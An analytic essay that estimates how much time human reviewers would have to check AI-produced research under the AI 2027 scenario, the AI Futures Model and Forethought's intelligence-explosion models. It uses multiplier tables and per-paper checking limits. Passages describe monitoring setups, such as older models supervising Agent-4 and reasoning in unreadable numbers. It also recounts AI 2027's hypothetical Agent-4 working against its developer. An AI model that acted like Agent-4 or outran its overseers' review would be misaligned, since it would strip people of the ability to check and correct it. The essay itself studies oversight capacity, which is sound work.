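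Dean labels his figures as quarterly averages, but this doesn't fit the scenario very well. The multiplier is 25 in August and reaches 50 only in September, so 50 looks more like the value at the end of the quarter. The difference between 4 and 5 for the superhuman coder may be left over from an earlier draft, since the forecasters say they kept adjusting their estimates after settling the scenario's course.

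From the first quarter to the last, tokens rise less than fourfold and computing power for experiments rises about fivefold, while the multiplier rises 500-fold. Almost all of the growth must therefore come from better AI researchers. Reviewers would have somewhat more text to read, but each page would represent far more research.

### How much checking each milestone leaves time for

Suppose all 1,000 researchers review full time instead of doing research, and must check everything. They can then keep up only if checking a piece of work takes at most $1/m$ of the time people would need to produce it. The table also gives this limit in hours per paper, assuming as before that people take 960 hours to produce a paper.

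| Milestone | Output, researcher-years a month | Highest checking cost, all 1,000 reviewing | Hours per paper | Highest checking cost, 200 reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 417 | 20% | 192 | 4% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 2,083 | 4% | 38 | 0.8% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 20,833 | 0.4% | 3.8 | 0.08% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 166,667 | 0.05% | 0.5 | 0.01% |

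When the superhuman coder arrives, the whole staff could rebuild the easier papers from scratch. At a multiplier of 25, they could give each paper four peer reviews or rerun the code for most papers. At 250, they would have time to read each paper carefully but not to review it properly, and at 2,000 they could do little more than skim. A team of 200 reviewers could give each paper at most four peer reviews at a multiplier of 5, and only one at 25.

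These limits are as uncertain as the multipliers. The multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher has an interval of 8 to 139. At 8, checking could take at most 12.5% of the time the staff would need to do the work, or 120 hours a paper. At 139, it could take at most 0.7%, or 7 hours. Over the period from superhuman coder to superintelligence, 1,000 reviewers would have 13 months to check 118 years of the staff's work, so checking could take an average of at most 0.9% of the staff's time, or about nine hours a paper.

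All of these limits are for progress-equivalent output. If people had to check all the labour, which would be 900 times their own, checking could take at most 0.11% of the time a person would need to do the work, or about an hour for six months of work.

### What happens to the reviewers in the scenario

AI 2027 estimates that in April 2027, people will need "several days to double-check" what Agent-3 does in a day. It doesn't make clear whether this means the work of one AI coder or of the whole AI workforce, and the estimate of review time depends on which it is.

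Suppose "several" means three to five. One superhuman coder does 30 days of human work in a day, so if a person needs three to five days to check it, checking takes 10% to 17% as long as a person would need to do the work. The limit at a multiplier of 4 is 25%, so the staff could keep up with the useful output if they did little else. If instead the entire staff needs three to five days to check what the entire AI workforce does in one, they would fall two to four days further behind every day. A day's progress at a multiplier of 4 is worth four days of the staff's own work, so checking would take 75% to 125% as long as doing the work themselves.

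OpenBrain uses an older model, Agent-2, to supervise Agent-3. This keeps the human monitors' workload manageable, but Agent-2 is less capable than Agent-3. People can look at only a small fraction of what Agent-3 writes. Dean allocates 3% to 4% of OpenBrain's computing power in 2027 to monitoring, on the rough assumption that a model that takes a tenth as much computing power to run checks half of all the text. Automated monitoring can grow with the output, while the number of human reviewers stays about the same.

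By June the multiplier is 10. Most of the staff can no longer contribute anything useful. The best researchers work in shifts around the clock and spend most of their time trying to keep up with the results. When they propose an experiment, the AI systems often respond immediately with a report showing that the AIs tested the idea three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. But research would still slow by half without these researchers, because some of their judgement about what to study is hard to replace. If they all switched to reviewing, the multiplier would drop to about 5, and they could keep up if checking the work took at most 20% of the time humans would need to do it, rather than 10%.

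In AI 2027, the multiplier reaches 50 in September, and the staff "can barely follow along anymore". But if the staff did nothing but review, they would still have 19 hours for each paper, enough for three peer reviews.

Part of the difference is that few people can review the work. Early in 2027, OpenBrain limits full knowledge of its best model to a small group. Kokotajlo and Lifland put 200 of the company's researchers in this group. Of these, 25 work on security, monitoring and control, and 10 work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If the group had not grown by September, those 35 people would have about 24 minutes for each paper.

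The work has also become harder to follow. Agent-4, which has replaced Agent-3 as the company's best model, is better at AI research than any human. The systems now reason in long lists of numbers instead of English, and people can't read these lists directly. Each piece of work therefore takes longer to check, just as the multiplier leaves people less time to check it.

### Whether one slow step limits the whole

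A common objection to multipliers this large comes from Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share $p$ of the work by a factor $s$ and leaves the rest alone, the whole process speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

However large $s$ becomes, this can't exceed $1/(1-p)$. If gathering data from people takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, research as a whole can go at most ten times faster. A multiplier of 25 would require AI to speed up at least 96% of the work, and a multiplier of 2,000 would require 99.95%. The remaining 4% and 0.05% match the highest values for checking in the table, because human checking doesn't get faster either.

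Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, an essay on the scenario's assumptions, makes a similar argument about the superhuman coder. Engineers spend much of their time on work other than coding, so automating 80% of their work would take much broader abilities than AI systems had in 2025. Even that would not make progress five times faster, because it also depends on computing power and data.

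Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the time researchers spend on each task today doesn't limit the speed of the whole process. In their example, an AI system is excellent at choosing experiments but no faster at carrying them out, which takes half of researchers' time. If researchers learned ten times as much from each experiment, they would need only a tenth as many, and the speedup could go well beyond the factor of 2 that Amdahl's law seems to allow. They also expect synthetic data to replace much of the data that companies now gather from people.

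This reply is mathematically correct. Amdahl's law limits the speedup on a fixed list of tasks, and better judgement changes the list. Whether judgement can improve that much is an empirical question, and there is little evidence. Second Thoughts sketches one way to reach a speedup of 2,500, its figure for superintelligence. AI systems would have to choose experiments ten times better, learn five times as much from each, avoid bugs that would have wasted half of them, and use a twenty-fifth of the computing power for each. Any one of these would be remarkable. The takeoff forecast supports its own large gains mainly with the survey of eight people, who were comparing human researchers with one another.

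Some of the disagreement is about dates. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher does the whole job 30 times faster than the best human, so no important mental task still runs at human speed. Someone who expects AI to stay poor at a necessary part of research therefore has reason to doubt that this milestone will arrive by August 2027, rather than the multiplier that follows it.

Other steps are slow because they depend on the outside world. Second Thoughts gives the example of Waymo, whose driverless cars began honking at one another at night when many parked in the same San Francisco lot. Nobody at the company seems to have expected this, and they found out only by using the cars. The scenario's pace would leave little time for such discoveries, so simulated tests would have to work extremely well.

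### Compulsory review as a speed limit

AI can take over most slow steps in research, but by definition not human review. If a company lets nobody build on a result until a person has checked it, its progress multiplier can't exceed the break-even value. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff and 200 reviewers, and each paper gets the equivalent of four peer reviews, so that checking takes 2.5% as much work as the research. Its multiplier is then limited to 8. Even if its AI systems were capable of 25, the company would make only eight weeks of progress each week. The other results would pile up unused, or managers would run fewer copies.

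Output therefore outruns human review only if the company uses work that nobody has checked. The takeoff forecast implicitly assumes that it does, or that checking takes very little time. None of the factors behind the 5 or the 25 allows time for people to check the work. Including that time would make the dates much later. At a constant multiplier of 8, the 19 years of unaided work between the superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher would take about 2.4 years, compared with the forecast's median of 0.3 years. The next step, to artificial superintelligence, would take another 12 years.

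Review can slow research even when there are enough reviewers. Suppose a project would take people 25 days and AI systems finish it in one. If a person then needs a day to approve the result before the next project can start, each round takes two days and the effective multiplier is 12.5. Infinitely fast AI systems would raise it only to 25. The company could run many independent projects at once, or it could review only after a long series of projects. If it delayed review, an early mistake could spoil every later project in the series.

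The reply to Amdahl's law applies to review too, up to a point. If AI systems choose experiments so well that one replaces ten, reviewers have one report to check instead of ten for the same progress. In the takeoff forecast, all of the rise from 25 to 250 comes from better choice of experiments. The reviewers who could keep up at 25 could also keep up at 250 if each of these experiments took no longer to check than an ordinary one, but that is doubtful when the results come from a system far more capable than the people checking them. Extra speed and extra copies don't reduce the checking needed per unit of progress, because they produce more experiments rather than better ones.

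A high multiplier may also not last long. AI 2027 points out that if unaided research would run into diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, research at a multiplier of 100 would reach them after 18 to 37 days. The company could then pause research and catch up on checking. If checking takes 2.5% of the time that unaided staff would need to do the research, its whole staff could check everything in about 6 to 13 weeks. But by then the company might already be relying on systems that the unchecked research had produced.

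AI 2027 has two endings, which depend on whether the company keeps using Agent-4. In October 2027, there are signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. In one ending, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Older models still review every line of its code, but the people in charge largely ignore the warnings.

In AI 2027's other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers and builds a new model, Safer-1, that reasons in English so people can follow its thinking. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with the 70-fold Agent-4 could have reached. At this 3.5-fold lower speed, a full staff could keep up if checking the research took up to 5% of the time humans would need to do it, rather than 1.4%. Readable reasoning should also make the work faster to check.

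Even then, people don't check everything in depth. According to *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, AI systems still do most of the intellectual work and all of the coding. People read the experiment reports and the safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe to use. The outside researchers increase the company's alignment expertise fivefold, which suggests a team of about 50. If they had to review all of OpenBrain's research at a multiplier of 20, they would have about an hour and a half for each paper, enough to read it but not to rerun its code.

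## The AI Futures Model and its 2026 revisions

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the forecasts behind its AI 2027 scenario with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model covers the whole path from coding assistants to superintelligence, whereas AI 2027 used one model for the arrival of the superhuman coder and another for what came after. In the new model, AI systems speed up research much less before they take over all the coding, so human reviewers have more time than in the AI 2027 scenario.

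### Three stages

The model's first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. If someone sent it back to the present day, it would get as much done alone as the human coders do without AI. This requirement is lower than the one for the superhuman coder, which had to match a staff 30 times as large and 30 times as fast.

To estimate when AI would reach this milestone, the forecasters started from the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. They extrapolated the trend tracked by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and guessed how long a horizon an AI would need to replace the coders. They also adjusted for slower growth in computing power and staff and for AI's own contribution to research, and they factored in their belief that each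 doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

Next, AI systems acquire research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends when an AI's taste matches that of the company's best researcher, which makes it a superhuman AI researcher.

After that, progress depends on a feedback loop. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, which produces better AI systems, which have better taste. Meanwhile, new ideas get harder to find. In an interview with Daniel Filan (Filan, 2026, in *50*), Lifland explained how the model compares these two effects. Suppose that making the software ten times as efficient improves taste enough to multiply research effort by $10^M$, and that the next tenfold gain requires $10^\beta$ times as much accumulated research. If $M$ is greater than $\beta$, progress keeps accelerating without new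 chips.

With Lifland's median settings for December, each doubling of the research speedup takes 20% longer than the one before if only research taste is improving, whereas in AI 2027 each took about a third less time. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. Superintelligence is still possible if the doublings slow down, because the model also lets the company keep buying chips.

### How labour and computing power become a speedup

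The model divides coding into many tasks. The share that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as models become more capable, and people move to the tasks that remain. Work on one task can only slightly replace work on another, so a few tasks that AI can't do will limit the total. The coding uplift, $u$, is the total coding labour from people and AI divided by what the people would supply unaided.

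To allow for the lower value of parallel work, the model takes roughly the square root of the labour. Twenty times as much coding labour counts as about 4.5 times the coding speed. The model then combines coding speed $L$ with computing power for experiments $C$ to get the rate at which the company can run experiments:

$$X = \left(\alpha C^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $C$, $L$ and $X$ all equal 1 for the unaided team, and $C$ already includes a discount for diminishing returns. The median estimate of $\rho$ is about −0.155, and because $\rho$ is negative, no amount of coding labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Lifland told Filan that unlimited coding labour would speed up research about 15-fold if taste and computing power stayed the same, which implies that $\alpha$ is about 0.66.

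Research effort is $X$ multiplied by research taste, and the progress multiplier $m$ is that effort divided by the unaided team's effort. In December the forecasters estimated that the best researchers at a company get 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher.

By these numbers, fast coding alone speeds up progress surprisingly little. With computing power and taste held fixed, a coding uplift of 20 produces a progress multiplier of only 1.6. If the AI systems also chose experiments as well as the company's best researcher, the multiplier would be about 6. Coding would probably be faster still by then, but even unlimited coding would raise the multiplier only to about 55. AI 2027's figure of 25 for the superhuman AI researcher falls between those two values.

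METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, gives a similar answer for labour, using eight parameters instead of 33 and treating all research work as one kind of labour. Under its assumptions about returns to labour, 20 times as much labour would multiply research output by 1.3 to 2.9.

### Why coding automation moved back

With Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 in the old model and in December 2031 in the new one. The difference is five years, or a little over three if time horizons in the old model grow at a steady exponential rate. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to a smaller speedup from AI before the milestone. It attributes about one year each to slower projected growth in chips and staff, to counting computing power for experiments as an input, and to revised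 estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow.

The speedup is smaller partly because the new model corrects a mistake. The old model assumed that a speedup of 2 would double the growth rate of software efficiency for as long as the speedup lasted, but faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Lifland gives the extreme example of an AI that speeds up research a million-fold. It would transform research today, but if it arrives when algorithms are almost as efficient as they can be, it can make hardly any further progress.

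The old model also overestimated the speedup from AI systems on the way to the superhuman coder. It assumed that a system halfway there would provide half of the speedup, measured in doublings, so a multiplier of 5 at the end implied about 2.2 at the midpoint. The forecasters found that a bug caused half of the difference between the old and new intermediate values, and their more optimistic method of estimating them caused the rest.

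Diminishing returns delay the milestones, but they don't make reviewing easier at a given multiplier. The unaided team in the comparison faces the same harder problems, so a laboratory with a multiplier of 5 still has to check five times as much research as its staff would produce unaided, even if its models are improving no faster than before.

### The updates of April and August 2026

By April the forecasters had moved about halfway back toward their earlier forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), coding agents had improved faster than they expected. They shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also decided that an automated coder would need a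 time horizon of one year, rather than three, at an 80% success rate.

Lifland's requirement was 125 years. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project showed how this disagreement affects Kokotajlo's forecast. Using Lifland's doubling time moves the date from June to October 2028, and also using his 125-year requirement moves it to December 2029. Going from one year to 125 takes seven doublings, which would take 31 months at a steady 4.5 months each. The model completes them in 14 months because it assumes that the doublings get faster.

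The model's weakest point is its assumption about how quickly the doublings in AI time horizons speed up. Kwa found that changing this rate could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and he argued that time horizons are too poorly defined to show which rate is right. He preferred to work from direct estimates of how much AI speeds up research.

On 16 August the AI Futures Project similarly added two more ways of forecasting when the automated coder will arrive, one based on coding uplift and the other on the revenue of the leading AI company. It gave uplift the most weight, and its forecasts became slightly earlier. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, even though he had chosen the inputs without calculating the results. The agreement is some evidence for that date, but the same people picked the inputs for every method, and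 they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

The forecasters also compared events with their AI 2027 scenario and judged that reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. By their formula, the automated coder would then arrive between March and October 2027. But the pace figure averages several measures, and research uplift was much further behind than the others, partly because the forecasters now think they overestimated uplift at the scenario's start. Uplift is the measure that matters for reviewers, so the average overstates how closely the scenario matches the reviewers' situation.

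The AI Futures Project had posted no further timelines update by 2 October 2026.

### When code and findings outrun review

The August update includes a simple rule, which the forecasters consider the best simple model of when the automated coder will arrive. The gain from AI, $u - 1$, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median for the interval is five months, so after $t$ months

$$u(t) = 1 + (u_0 - 1)\,2^{t/5}$$

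Subtracting one makes sense because an uplift of 1 means no help. If the uplift started at 1.5, it would reach 2 after five months, 5 after 15 months and 20 after about 26 months. Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 for August 2026, which would bring each of these dates forward by five months. He expects the automated coder to arrive when the uplift is about 20.

These figures describe coding labour, not progress, and determine how much code there is to check. The volume of findings depends on the progress multiplier that faster coding produces, which is much lower. The table shows how much time 200 reviewers for a staff of 1,000 would have in each case, using December's median values to convert uplift into progress.

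| Coding uplift | Date, starting from 2 in August 2026 | Time to check code that takes a person 40 hours | Progress multiplier from coding alone | Time to check a 960-hour paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | August 2026 | 4 hours | 1.1 | 171 hours |
| 5 | June 2027 | 1.6 hours | 1.3 | 147 hours |
| 20 | May 2028 | 24 minutes | 1.6 | 119 hours |

Code would therefore outrun review long before findings did. At an uplift of 20, reviewers would have 24 minutes to check the amount of code a person writes in a week, but they could still spend about three weeks on each paper, just enough time to rebuild the easiest experiments from scratch. This comparison assumes that every hour of coding labour produces something to check. AI systems may well write longer programs for the same result, which would leave reviewers even less time per line.

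Reviewers would have less time for each paper once AI systems have good research taste. At a multiplier of 6, the same reviewers would have 32 hours per paper, enough for four peer reviews. How soon that happens depends on how long the stages after the automated coder take, and the forecasters disagree about this too. With Kokotajlo's April settings, going from the automated coder to superintelligence takes a year. Substituting Lifland's estimate of how fast taste improves lengthens that to 1.75 years. Reviewers would lose most of their remaining time during that period.

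AI systems' research taste may already be improving faster than Lifland thought. In unpublished preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. Lifland slightly raised his estimate in response. These tasks are probably easier than setting a laboratory's direction, so the results don't establish that AI systems could take over that work.

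### How solid the growth rule is

Kokotajlo's starting value of 2 is a judgement between widely differing estimates. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift, and the geometric mean of their answers was 4. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7 for all research labour, which suggests a higher figure for coding.

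The uplift would take 44 months to reach 20 if it starts at 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, and 13 months if it starts at 4. It would therefore reach 20 between September 2027 and spring 2030, and that whole range comes from uncertainty about how much AI helps today.

Better measurements may be hard to get. Filan says that METR can no longer really measure uplift because nobody wants to give up using AI for the comparison. Code output is easier to measure, but it has to be converted into productivity, as METR (2026) did for Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per engineer. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI doesn't help with the other half, eight times the code makes them $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, times as productive. This treats every line as equally valuable, but code that an engineer wouldn't have bothered to write by hand is presumably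 worth less.

The evidence for the five-month doubling time is also mostly self-reported. Anthropic's surveys gave an uplift of 1.25 for an earlier model and 4 for Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. The gain (uplift minus one) therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its date, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who think the growth is slower.

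He argues that exaggeration by staff wouldn't distort the growth rate unless it was getting worse. This is true if people exaggerate the gain by a constant factor, but not if they exaggerate their total speed by a constant factor. If both survey answers were divided by 1.2, the gain would grow from 0.04 to 2.3, which is nearly six doublings instead of 3.6. The correction has such a large effect because the earlier answer was close to 1. The surveys also summarise different groups in different ways, and the figure of 1.25 is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool. The surveys are good evidence that uplift grew quickly, but they are too imprecise to show whether it doubled every three months or every six.

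A shortage of computing power could also slow growth. Lifland expects the growth of both chips and research staff to slow sharply in the 2030s, which is one reason his forecast has a long tail of late dates. If the slowdown came early and the doubling time rose to ten months once the uplift reached 5, the uplift would reach 20 in spring 2029, a year later than in the table. In the full model, the gain grows faster than under the simple rule as AI takes over the last coding tasks, which would make the date earlier.

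Even the threshold of 20 is a guess. The full model gives 32, which Kokotajlo lowered to 20 because the model doesn't allow for AI systems doing some tasks less efficiently than people. At a five-month doubling time, the difference is less than four months. A reader of the August update made a more basic objection, that even a large speedup for human coders doesn't show that AI could work without them. If the coders' remaining job is to catch the AI's mistakes, the uplift could pass 20 while the company still needed all of them.

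Kokotajlo doesn't much trust the model's forecast of when the automated coder will arrive, and he trusts its forecast of what follows even less. Lifland says the speed at which taste improves is the most important parameter for a fast takeoff, and that almost nobody has studied it publicly. He also worries about shortages of training data and undiscovered mistakes in the model. Brendan Halstead, their co-author, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

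Halstead also suggests that progress may come to depend on how trustworthy AI systems are and how well they reason, rather than on their technical skill. Weak reasoning and a lack of trustworthiness already limit today's uplift, so the trend includes their effect. But if reasoning and trustworthiness improve more slowly than coding ability, they will become the main obstacle and the trend will slow. This could happen, for example, if people have to spend more and more of their time checking what the AI systems produce. The forecasts don't account for a company choosing to wait for its reviewers, because since August the forecasters have explicitly assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

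## Forethought's models of a software intelligence explosion

Each time automated researchers improve a company's software, the company gets more research labour from the same chips, but the next improvement becomes harder to find. The AI Futures Model uses 33 parameters to calculate which effect is stronger. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, uses a simpler model in which the answer depends mainly on one number, $r$.

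### The returns parameter

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that the extra labour could outweigh the extra difficulty, so that software would improve faster and faster without new chips. Whether this happens depends on $r$, the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the research done so far. Quality doubles when the same chips can do twice as much work.

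Take $r = 2$. One doubling of cumulative effort gives two doublings of software, so a single software doubling needs cumulative effort to grow by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The next software doubling then takes 1.41 times as much research as the last one did. But the company now has twice as much AI labour, so it takes only 0.71 times as long. In general, each doubling takes

$$2^{1/r - 1}$$

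times as long as the one before. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes two months:

| $r$ | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 months | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 62 months |
| 1 | 2 months | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 2 months | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 8 months |
| 2 | 2 months | 1.4 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 5.6 months |

At $r = 1$ the two effects cancel. Progress slows if $r$ is lower and accelerates if it is higher. At $r = 2$ the tenth doubling would take less than three days, and the formula implies infinitely many doublings within seven months. Real progress would have to stop accelerating before then. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the acceleration would probably end when the time needed to produce each new generation of AI can't get any shorter.

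The reviewers' problem gets worse in every row of the table. Each software doubling doubles the research labour, whatever $r$ is, so after five doublings the company has 32 times as much. This takes just over five years at $r = 0.5$ and less than six months at $r = 2$. A low $r$ gives the company longer to prepare but doesn't keep the output within the reviewers' capacity.

### How large r is

Researchers estimate $r$ by comparing how much software has improved with how much research went into it. *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, January 2026) uses a range of 0.83 to 1.3, from earlier work on chess engines and computer vision. At 0.83, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and at 1.3 it takes about 15% less time.

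Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated $r$ for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability was above 1, but the ranges were wide and extended below 1. They consider the data very weak, because their measures of both the research and the improvement are poor. In a separate attempt, the same researchers estimated $r$ at 1.2 to 1.8 for frontier laboratories. Davidson and colleagues preferred the lower range. The method works best when research has long been growing steadily, but AI research has been booming.

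All these estimates also describe human researchers. A field that hires quickly may have to take on weaker people, which makes extra effort look less productive than it is. Copies of an AI system would all be equally good, so $r$ could be higher for them. Blind spots shared by the copies would lower $r$.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, raises two more problems in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. It thinks some analyses used estimates of past software progress that were too low, and correcting them would make an explosion more likely. But much of the measured progress may have come from a few innovations that only help much when a company trains with a lot of computing power. AI researchers may find it hard to discover more of these with a fixed supply of chips, which would make an explosion less likely.

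Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. It gives 65% for the loop in which AI systems improve chip technology and 80% for the loop in which they expand chip production. These two loops involve factories, so they would presumably take longer to get going.

### Three or ten years of progress in one

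To work out how many reviewers it needs, a company would have to know how fast research would be going at the start and how far it could go, as well as whether it would accelerate. Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate both speed and extent in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They start from the point at which AI systems can do all of a company's AI research. They assume that software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as its recent pace, that $r$ is between 0.4 and 3.6, and that another 6 to 16 years' worth of progress is possible before software reaches its limits.

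Davidson and Houlden put the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of fitting in more than ten years at about 20%. The 60% can be higher than Forethought's even odds that progress accelerates because a large enough initial speedup would produce three years of progress in a year even if the pace then fell. Ten years is much harder to reach, partly because software may not have ten years of improvement left. They based both probabilities on wide ranges chosen by judgement, and assumed that full automation had already happened.

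By three years of progress in one year, Davidson and Houlden mean that software alone achieves what chips and software together would normally achieve in three years. If software normally supplies about half of total progress, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed, it would have to improve six times as fast as usual, on average. Ten years of total progress in one year would take an average software multiplier of 20. If the figures are read as years of software progress alone, the multipliers are 3 and 10. The table gives both readings for a staff of 1,000, with people checking everything and 960 hours of work behind each paper.

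| Progress in one year | Average multiplier | Output, researcher-years a month | Highest checking cost, all 1,000 reviewing | Highest checking cost, 200 reviewing | Hours per paper, 200 reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years of software progress | 3 | 250 | 33% | 6.7% | 64 |
| 3 years of total progress | 6 | 500 | 17% | 3.3% | 32 |
| 10 years of software progress | 10 | 833 | 10% | 2% | 19 |
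| 10 years of total progress | 20 | 1,667 | 5% | 1% | 10 |

At an average of 20, a team of 200 could give each paper only one peer review.

If progress is accelerating, the average understates how fast it gets. In the run with $r = 2$, the fifth doubling is 2.2 times as fast as the average for all five. A company that averaged 6 over such a run would finish it at about 13.5, and its 200 reviewers would then have 14 hours for each paper, instead of the 32 they would have at the average pace.

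The table probably understates the output even on average, because Davidson and Houlden compare progress with its recent pace, not with the pace an unaided staff would manage on the same harder problems. Suppose $r$ is 1.2. After five doublings, software is improving 1.8 times as fast as at the start, but the next doubling takes 18 times as much research as the first, so the company is doing about 32 times as much research a month. If the amount to check grows in proportion, the reviewers have a thirty-second as much time per paper as at the start, even though progress is less than twice as fast. This calculation uses the simplest form of the model, in which twice the labour does twice the research. The increase would be smaller if the extra researchers spent much of their time waiting for computing power.

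### What five AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports the interviews with five AI researchers that AI 2027 used for one of its two estimates of the multiplier. They took place in March 2024 and concerned a 900-fold rise in research labour, with chips for experiments increasing at their usual rate. The average that AI 2027 took from the answers conceals a lot of disagreement. Dividing the years of normal progress by the time each researcher thought they would take gives these speedups:

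| Researcher | Over 3 years of normal progress | Over 10 years | Over another period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2–2.5 | 3 (30 years) |
| 2 | | | 3.3 (5 years) |
| 3 | | | 20 (60 years) |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5–3.3 | |
| 5 | 3 | 5–10 | |

Three of them gave estimates for more than one period. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the pace to rise. Researcher 4 expected a burst of progress at ten times the normal speed, followed by a slowdown, and stressed that the estimates were very uncertain. So even this small group disagreed about whether the pace would rise or fall, which $r$ is meant to predict.

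Most of the researchers thought the time it takes to run experiments would be the main limit. One said it already was, because experiments were waiting for chips. Small experiments would speed up more, because most of the time they take is spent on coding. But a result from a small model may not carry over to a large one. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-2.

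The researchers disagreed about how much more AI research could be done with the same chips. Researcher 5 thought that eliminating every bug would speed up experiments by only 5%, while researchers 3 and 4 thought it would make them two to five times as fast. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a bug. Avoiding bugs would save much more time if the term includes running an experiment and then realising that the question was misguided.

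The researchers expected overall progress to be 2 to 20 times as fast as normal. Since chips improve at their normal rate in this scenario, all of the acceleration would have to come from software. If software normally accounts for half of progress, it would have to improve 3 to 39 times as fast. A team of 200 reviewers would then have about 64 hours for each paper at the slowest of these rates and about 5 hours at the fastest.

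One interviewee quoted in the report expected the AI researchers to write well-documented code with tests, and to log why they ran each experiment and what they learned, which would make their work faster to check. Another thought that so many researchers might just make work for one another, with "all having to review each other's pull requests for code" (proposed changes to shared code). In that case, review could slow the AI researchers down even before any human got involved.

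Five people are a very small sample, and the interviewers found them through their professional networks. Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The interviews also took place before AI agents could do much research, so the interviewees had never worked with such agents.

### The dispute over computing power

Epoch AI has turned the interviewees' worry into an economic argument. If experiments and ideas are complements, so that plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of the other, software progress can accelerate only until computing power runs short. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* analyzes this argument using the same type of formula as the AI Futures Model, in which $\rho$ sets the strength of the bottleneck. With $\rho$ at −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers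 would make software progress only about 30 times as fast.

By this formula, 900 times the labour would make progress about ten times as fast, which is in the middle of the interviewees' range. But a small change in $\rho$ makes an enormous difference. If labour and computing power have equal weight, the ceiling is $2^{-1/\rho}$:

| $\rho$ | Highest possible multiplier | Hours per paper, 200 reviewing |
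|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 0.2 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 6 |
| −0.33 | 8 | 24 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 48 |

At −0.5, the shortage of chips would hold down output enough to spare reviewers much of their work, but at −0.1 it would hardly help. Epoch AI says it knows of no good estimate of this parameter for AI research and uses other parts of the economy for comparison. Those comparisons may not be much use, since no ordinary business has ever increased its labour 900-fold while keeping the same equipment.

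Eth and Davidson reply that computing power isn't really a fixed input, because better algorithms also let the company run more experiments and training runs on the same chips. If each software doubling halves the computing power an experiment needs, the number of experiments doubles along with labour. In the formula, research then doubles too and has no ceiling.

The reply works only if the AI researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size. If they have to test each idea on a model close to the company's best, better algorithms won't necessarily reduce the compute each test needs, because the company will use the compute it saves to build bigger or better models. This is why innovations that help only at large scale matter so much to Epoch AI's argument. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI, Josephson likewise treats it as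 a crux whether important improvements found on small models work on large ones.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If laboratories needed the two in roughly fixed proportions, the share of their budgets spent on computing power should have fallen. It did not, which suggests that computing power and labour can replace each other fairly well.

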